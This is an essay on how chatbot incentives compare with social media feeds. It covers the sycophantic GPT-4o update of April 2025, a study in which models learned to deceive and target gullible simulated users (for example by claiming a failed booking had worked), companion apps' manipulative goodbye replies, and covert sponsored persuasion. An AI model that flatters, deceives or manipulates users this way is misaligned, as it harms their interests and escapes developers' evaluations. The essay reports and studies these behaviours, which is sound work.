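Ruth's video site could show her only clips that somebody had already made. A chatbot writes each reply for the person it is talking to, may remember what they said months ago, and can increasingly act for them. This gives a company more ways to please or steer someone than a feed does. It also changes what the company gains from doing so, so the evidence on feeds doesn't apply directly to chatbots.

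| | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Mostly a weighted sum of predicted reactions | Several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply |
| Feedback from users | Clicks, replies, shares, viewing time | Thumbs up or down, choices between two replies, usage patterns |
| Possible outputs | Existing posts, in some order | Any text, and often images or actions |
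| Visible to outsiders | The posts and their order, if users install a browser extension | Replies to test questions, but few real conversations |

The biggest difference between feeds and chatbots is probably the range of what they can show a user. If nobody has posted that Ruth's plan to open a restaurant is brilliant, no feed can show her such a post, but a chatbot can write one in seconds. A chatbot can also usefully ask people what they want, which feeds do badly. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) imagines "attention guardians", software agents that would talk to people about what they value and choose content accordingly, instead of guessing from clicks. *Lecture II* (2024) makes a similar proposal but concedes that such agents might work poorly without behavioural data from millions of users.

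Outsiders can put test questions to a chatbot more easily than they can collect people's feeds. But chatbots have no equivalent of the chronological feed that Milli and colleagues compared with Twitter's ranking. The natural comparison is with the same model trained without the change being studied, and usually only the developer has that version.

### How approval enters training

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to give good replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage. The model imitates ideal responses, then writes its own responses to many prompts. The developer scores these using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals and their weights shape how the model behaves, much as the weights in X's formula shape a feed.

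Suppose a developer scores each reply by its quality plus w times the user's expected approval. Someone asks about leaving their job to sell candles. Reply A points out a hole in the budget and gets 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for approval. Reply B is full of praise and gets 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. With w = 0.2, A wins 0.98 to 0.78. With w = 1, B wins 1.5 to 1.3. B wins whenever w is above 0.6. Real systems are more complicated, and OpenAI doesn't publish its weights.

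User approval is a useful signal because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it misleads when users can't tell that an answer is bad, or when they enjoy hearing that they are right. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than to a click, so replacing behavioural data with people's own judgements doesn't automatically solve the problem. People rate a chatbot's answer on the spot, before they have acted on it and seen the result.

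### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of the changes was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

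OpenAI's checks before the release failed to identify the model's sycophancy, which no evaluation measured. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users. The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Such a test is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to please people too much, because pleasing them improves its results.

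This is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no measurements and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so a chatbot can become sycophantic even without ads. Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar point about subscription services that judge their recommendations by hours watched.

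OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Optimising for long-term satisfaction has the same drawback as optimising a feed for retention, because it gives the system the longer horizon in Russell's argument.

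OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, brought GPT-4o back for paying users after many complained, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The complaints show that some people had become attached to the model even without the April update.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens if a developer relies on user feedback alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. It replied to simulated users, and another language model played those users and rated the replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process. There were 128,000 different starting situations, of four kinds:

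| Conversation | What earned good feedback | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | No mention of an error | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A user who goes ahead has a good time and rates later replies higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
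| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved worse after this training.

Most people in a therapy-like chat wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. When just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to treat them badly and everyone else well.

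A made-up example shows why training can favour this. Suppose 98% of users like sound advice and dislike encouragement, while the other 2% have the opposite preference. A liked reply scores +1 and a disliked one −1. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. One that encourages everyone averages −0.96, so training would quickly eliminate that behaviour. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it likes scores the maximum of 1. That is only 0.04 more than giving everyone sound advice, but no other behaviour scores as high.

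The chatbot could distinguish the groups because each conversation began with background on the user. For gameable users, this background implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the researchers left out the hint about gullibility. In a commercial product, a memory of past chats could supply similar clues. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about the individual rater.

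The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples, even until they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to nudge people out of booking instead, which is harder to spot. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training because the tests didn't imitate the users it had learned to target.

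Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers had instructed them to. As with the simulated recommenders, we don't know how many real people would respond that way. The 2% figure makes this less of a problem, because a small minority plausibly would reward harmful advice. But real feedback is also noisy, and developers combine it with other signals, so the experiment doesn't show that such a small incentive would still affect how a commercial model behaves.

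The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps. This training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two steps, so the chatbot didn't need a long horizon to learn manipulation. The concern about chatbots therefore doesn't depend on the most contested step in Russell's argument about feeds.

### Who pays for assistants

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 to people on its free and cheapest plans. By the end of August, ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). With more than a billion weekly users, that is about a dollar per user per year. It is also about 5% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts at $20 billion, and well short of the $2.5 billion that OpenAI had expected from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside.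 Still, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030. By October 2026, ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had used them (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*).

Rival assistants differ widely. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared what the companies' own documents stated in May 2026:

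| Assistant | Advertising |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below replies, on the free and cheapest plans |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below replies, chosen using the whole conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some countries within the AI summary |
| Meta AI | No paid placement disclosed, but chats may be used to personalise ads on Meta's other apps |
| Perplexity | Product listings that advertisers can't pay to appear in |
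| Claude | None, and a promise to stay that way |

Qiu and Mei left Google's Gemini app off the list because they found no official documents describing ads in it. The app has since passed a billion monthly users (Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reports that Google is hiring an engineering director to build ads for it.

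In ChatGPT, one language model interprets the conversation over several turns and selects candidate ads, while a separate system writes the reply (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026)). An auction then decides which ad appears, based mainly on relevance to the conversation but also on advertisers' bids. OpenAI says ads don't influence answers. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from its first six weeks of ads (Babu (2026), in *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*), but a pilot that short can't show how people will feel after years of ads.

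The way advertisers pay also affects the incentive to hold attention. A feed earns roughly in proportion to time spent, but most ChatGPT campaigns include bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, according to Axios (2026). A long, aimless chat is worth little to an advertiser who pays only for sales, so this kind of advertising gives a company less reason to hold attention than a feed has, and more reason to steer choices. But OpenAI also sells ads by the view and has tested a format that fills the wait while ChatGPT is working (Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*), which gives it some reason to encourage more requests.

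Qiu and Mei worry most about influence that doesn't look like an ad. They define commercial influence as

$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

The influence of a commercial intervention π is the probability that the assistant recommends product x to user u in context c with the intervention, minus the probability without it. If an assistant names a certain tent in 30% of such conversations with the intervention and 20% without it, the influence is ten percentage points. The intervention could be a paid mention, a more flattering framing of a type of product, a nudge towards an action, or a gradual change in what the user wants. Only the last is a preference shift. Qiu and Mei describe the evidence for everything beyond product mentions as fragmentary.

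Users may be able to protect themselves in simple cases. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) used twelve models to repeat earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, and found that a user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect in all twelve. However, people have to suspect a bias before they will type the request, and the paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that user education doesn't cover.

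### Companion apps and generated video

Companion apps are the chatbots most like feeds, because the conversation is the product and there is no task to finish. In a 2023 study, Irvine and colleagues openly aimed to keep users talking. They trained a model to predict which replies would do so, and the companion app Chai used it to choose among candidate replies, much as a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer. Like longer sessions on a feed, longer conversations don't show whether users were better off.

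Several legal actions target these products. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, sued the company in 2024. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle, so her case won't establish whether the design caused his death. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Legislators dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would also have restricted unpredictable rewards. The New Mexico order also covers Meta's chatbots.

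Feeds of generated video resemble ordinary feeds more than chatbots do. Meta launched Vibes in September 2025, and OpenAI launched its Sora app days later but announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. On both, people typed prompts to make clips and a recommender chose which clips to show others, so the ranking problem was much the same as on TikTok.

A feed that generated clips for each viewer might keep people watching longer, because it would never run out of clips that suited them. But it could also weaken one reason for a platform to change people's tastes, which is that some tastes have more videos to serve them than others. The platform would still have a reason to change tastes if people with some tastes watch more than people with others.

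### From selling attention to selling intentions

Cambridge researchers Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn argue that the attention economy may give way to an "intention economy", a market in signals of what people plan to do. In an example from their 2024 paper, quoted in Conversable Economist (2025), an assistant says: "You mentioned feeling overworked, shall I book you that movie ticket we'd talked about?" An advertiser would have bid in advance for the chance to prompt the user at that moment, and the assistant would have fitted its wording to the user's vocabulary, politics and liking for flattery. Chaudhary and Penn fear that companies will manipulate people's plans as well as predict them, including whom they vote for. The Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* extends the worry to assistants that profit from shaping which questions people think to ask.

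Chaudhary and Penn acknowledged in 2024 that the intention economy was "more aspiration than reality". The University of Cambridge's summary of their paper lists early signs of it, but these are mixed evidence. They include a 2023 call by OpenAI for data that expresses human intention, and an Apple tool that lets apps predict a user's next action so that Siri can suggest it. A phone can predict that someone will want their usual playlist without anyone having bid for that intention. ChatGPT's advertising is much better evidence, since it interprets intent over several turns and sells access to the result. It still lacks the most worrying part of their prediction, that an advertiser's bid would affect what the assistant itself says.

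*Conversable Economist* questions how much of this is new, noting that Vance Packard's 1957 book *The Hidden Persuaders* described how businesses and politicians manipulate people's desires. Search engines have also made money from users' intentions for decades, since someone who types "cheap flights to Rome" has revealed a plan. Chatbots can reach people before they have a plan, when they are only complaining about work, and can respond in conversation.

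Doc Searls used the term "intention economy" in 2012 for nearly the opposite idea, in which customers tell the market what they want and sellers respond. Writing for ProjectVRM (2026), Searls argues that AI agents could finally make this practical. An agent with a budget and a list of requirements has no attention to capture. Searls adds that this works only if people own and run their agents, but that today's assistants belong to large companies.

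### Where the analogy may fail

Companies that charge a flat fee for an assistant have a reason to discourage idle use. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent. The company keeps $15 if the subscriber gets 500 replies, but only $10 if they get another 500 by chatting to pass the time. On a free plan where each reply brings in two cents of advertising, the same idle chat would earn the company $5 after costs. Flat fees therefore reverse the incentive to lengthen sessions, but the company still has an incentive to make people dependent, because someone who feels they can't manage without an assistant is unlikely to cancel.

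Developers can also measure whether an assistant has done its job. When it writes code, for example, they can train it on whether the code passes tests, which flattery can't change. The booking experiment shows what can go wrong when the reward doesn't depend on the outcome. The chatbot was rewarded by a user who couldn't see whether the booking had gone through. A developer could have caught the chatbot's lie immediately by checking the booking system, but there is no such check for advice about a divorce.

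Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model shouldn't foster reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, and OpenAI's advertising principles say the company doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Social media companies seldom made such commitments, which give staff and regulators a standard to hold a company to. But OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released its sycophantic April 2025 update. Its A/B tests also looked at usage patterns, so the company could still favour a model that people use more, even if nobody trained it to hold their attention.

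Assistants that act for people may make attention matter less. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) argues that the web's economic model collapses if software reads the pages, because there is no human attention to sell. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect agents run by platforms to give the platforms even more control over what people notice and buy, and call for agents that users control. Gemini can already operate food and ride apps on some phones, though the user confirms the order (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*). This lets users reject an order they don't want, but it doesn't show them whether the assistant passed over a restaurant they would have liked better.

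## What studies of chatbot users have found

Even when a company has reasons to hold users' attention, steer them or flatter them, its chatbot may not do so, and users may not respond. Researchers who test this have an advantage over those who study feeds, because they can change one thing about how a language model talks and randomly assign people to the different versions. But these experiments are less realistic, since in most of them paid participants talk for a few minutes to a chatbot that no company offers.

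### Four weeks of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people agreed to talk to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

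As with feeds, the design affected how long people used the chatbot. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. The largest difference was under two minutes, and the gap between text and voice may partly reflect that listening to a reply takes longer than reading it.

On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change could be due to something else, such as the time of year.

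People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. But participants chose how long to keep talking after the first five minutes, so heavier use may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result, and adjusting for how lonely they were on the first day doesn't account for that.

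The comparisons between assigned versions are more reliable, though less so than they look. The two voice groups scored better than the text group on loneliness, dependence and problematic use, by 0.03 to 0.11 points on scales of about four or five points. Fang and colleagues adjusted these figures for time spent using the chatbot, which the version itself affected. If an engaging voice harmed people only by keeping them talking, comparing people who had talked for the same amount of time would miss the harm. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could have missed dependence that formed in the first few days.

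Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent on the chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that intimacy increases dependence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper on the same trial, found that people with high initial dependence improved more with the engaging voice than with text. Average dependence after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so the trial provides little evidence about people who are already heavily attached to a chatbot.

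### Saying goodbye to a companion

Unlike people closing a feed, some chatbot users say goodbye before they leave, and the chatbot can respond. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps reply. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. The researchers classed the reply as manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. The headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

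The audit can't show that the companies designed these replies. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object when a user leaves.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's reply to a goodbye can keep users talking. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion built on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

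| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

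The paper's claim that such replies raise engagement "up to 14×" appears to refer to the number of messages. The most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer. It also practically required an answer, since people naturally respond to "one more thing" by asking what it is.

Participants' reports suggest that curiosity and anger kept them talking, while guilt and enjoyment did not. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite. Notifications and cliffhangers also use curiosity to hold attention. The politeness is new, since people don't worry about offending features such as autoplay.

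A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the curiosity hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. The hook therefore doesn't seem to depend on a bond with the companion, but fifteen minutes is too short to test whether that holds for people who have talked to a companion for a year.

In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The arm-grabbing and "I exist solely for you" replies scored 74 and 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye and 43 for the curiosity hook. If real users react the same way, competition would discourage the crudest tactics but not the curiosity hook, which was the most effective.

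### Wanting more and liking it less

A habit can outlast the pleasure that started it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this happens with friendly chatbots. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and trained a vector that made its replies warmer and more personal when they added it to the model's internal activations:

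$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state, $v$ is the vector and λ sets how strongly the vector is applied. The chatbot simulated emotions and sought a relationship with the user at λ = 1, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 is about as warm as Llama with λ = 0.28.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of them had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, and most of those had used general-purpose assistants.

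In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Roughly half of this change came from people tiring of the warm versions and half from people coming to like the cold ones more. Ratings from a single session therefore overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later, which is a problem for any company that trains or tests its models on such ratings. Meta's very short feed experiments had a similar weakness.

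Wanting didn't fade in the same way. People with warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month. At the end, their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also 5.8 points stronger.

That last result is some of the best evidence that a system can change what people want. Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, measured the intention before and after, and asked about AI companionship in general, not just the participants' own chatbot. A separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later. But some participants may have discovered a taste that trying a friendly chatbot earlier would also have revealed. The trial also recorded people's intentions, not whether they acted on them.

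The evidence for growing attachment is weaker. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often a little sad when something ends. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye, but the warm and cold versions didn't differ significantly overall. The study also fixed the number of sessions, so it couldn't test whether people would have talked for longer than they had planned.

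Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and 14% showed the reverse. They estimate that the first pattern occurs in one additional person for every 23 given a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one. The researchers sorted people by whether their ratings of wanting and liking trended up or down, so noisy ratings would put some people in every category by chance.

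The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on users' emotional or social health. For emotional health, the confidence interval was only 0.05 standard deviations either way. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although memory is one of the features that worry critics most. People found warm versions no more helpful than cold ones, and the warmest version was less appealing than a moderately warm one.

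De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness. That may be compatible with the results of Kirk and colleagues, who also found that warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation. That benefit shrank over the month and didn't lead to lasting improvements in well-being.

### Sponsored recommendations

An assistant can promote a product by showing it first, as a shop or a feed does, or by arguing for it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared the two. They had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books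 at random to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
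| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score was the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22% of participants noticed bias when the chatbot persuaded them openly, and 15% when it hid what it was doing. The five models didn't differ significantly.

This is strong evidence that a chatbot can steer choices, but the comparison with search is less impressive than it sounds. The rate under chatbot persuasion was nearly three times the rate for the search page, but the search page had hardly any effect, and a shop would struggle to sell paid placements that worked so badly.

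Salvi and colleagues found no significant effect of labels on how often people chose sponsored books, but judging by the published standard errors, the labels could have reduced that rate by up to about 12 percentage points. More than half of the people who saw a warning still chose a sponsored book. In *Just Ask for a Table*, a short request from the user removed the bias from the models' recommendations. This may work better than labels because it changes what the assistant recommends instead of leaving the user to resist it.

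The experiment also doesn't show that anyone ended up with a worse book. The sponsored books were chosen at random, whereas a real company would probably promote those with the highest margins. When participants were offered a dollar in place of their book, about a third kept the book, whether or not the chatbot had persuaded them. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, but the same result would be expected if many of the books suited people about equally well. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1 point in the search group.

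OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers, so the persuasion groups show what an assistant could do, not what ChatGPT does now. Building ads into the answers would be technically easy. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier study of covert advertising, did it with a few lines of instructions that told the chatbot to mention a product "subtly and smoothly" and to adapt its pitch to the user's demographic profile.

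### Advice that takes the user's side

When people ask a chatbot about an argument with a friend, it gets only their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

The best-known part of this test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts that the forum had judged against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Random guessing would give about the same rate. Without posts that the forum had judged in the writer's favour, this part of the test can't show whether the models were flattering the writer or judging poorly. The comparison on general advice questions is better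 evidence, because the human advisers also endorsed many of the actions described there.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot didn't, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were at least twice as large in the first imagined-dispute experiment, perhaps because people are harder to sway about events they lived through.

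People also preferred the chatbot that took their side. In the live conversations, they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it 8 or 9% more, depending on the kind of trust, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People thought less of the advice when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

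The study's main limitation is that its live experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison. According to the 2025 preprint, both chatbots were versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The gap between the two groups may therefore come partly from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The researchers report that the flattering version endorsed actions about as often as commercial models do, so that half of the comparison is realistic, but few people use a chatbot that always disapproves of them. The experiment also doesn't establish that the flattered participants were mistaken, since some may have been in the right.

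When Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users what they wanted to see, they favoured a less angry feed than the one they had. Relying on users' ratings of chatbots, by contrast, would make flattery worse, because users rate flattering chatbots higher.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Chatbots can also influence opinions without giving advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

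Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same pattern in two more experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the study's publication in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Most participants were unaware of the influence. Telling them about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift, as Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports. The "Sponsored" labels on e-books also had little effect.

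*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with an assistant spend less effort searching their memories for ideas and more judging and developing the ones it suggests. If so, autocomplete works partly as a recommender does, by changing which options people see.

A short writing task shifted people's opinions about the death penalty, which is surprising because eight weeks of an outrage-heavy feed on Bluesky had no detectable effect on how extreme people's views were on abortion or gun control. Timing may explain some of the difference, since the writing experiments surveyed people straight after the task, when they may have wanted to sound consistent with what they had just argued. The task may also have had more effect because writing an argument is more active than scrolling past one.

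Chatbots can correct people as well as mislead them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

### What real conversations show

Experiments can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai. Most of these conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The classifier looked for three things that could leave a person less in charge of their own life:

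- The chatbot could distort the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming that the government is following them.
- The user hands over moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

Severe cases of the first kind made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. The overall rate is low partly because many conversations with Claude are about subjects where these problems are rare. Software development accounted for about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those showed a moderate or severe problem, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

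These figures describe the potential for harm, but Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. Most expressed no regret. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, such as by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably too low, because people don't always tell a chatbot how things turned out.

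The rates are rough for several reasons. Anthropic was studying its own product with its own model. The classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" rating could count as close enough to a "severe" one. The rates are also per conversation rather than per user, and one person in a crisis may have dozens of these conversations.

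In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. This matches Cheng and colleagues' experimental findings, and it comes from people using a real product for their own purposes. But few people rate their conversations, and those discussing a break-up may give a thumbs-up more readily than those debugging code, whatever the chatbot writes. Potentially harmful conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know whether the models changed or the people giving ratings did.

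People usually give these ratings before acting on the advice, so Anthropic could learn more by asking a sample of willing users a month later what they did with the advice and whether they would ask for it again.
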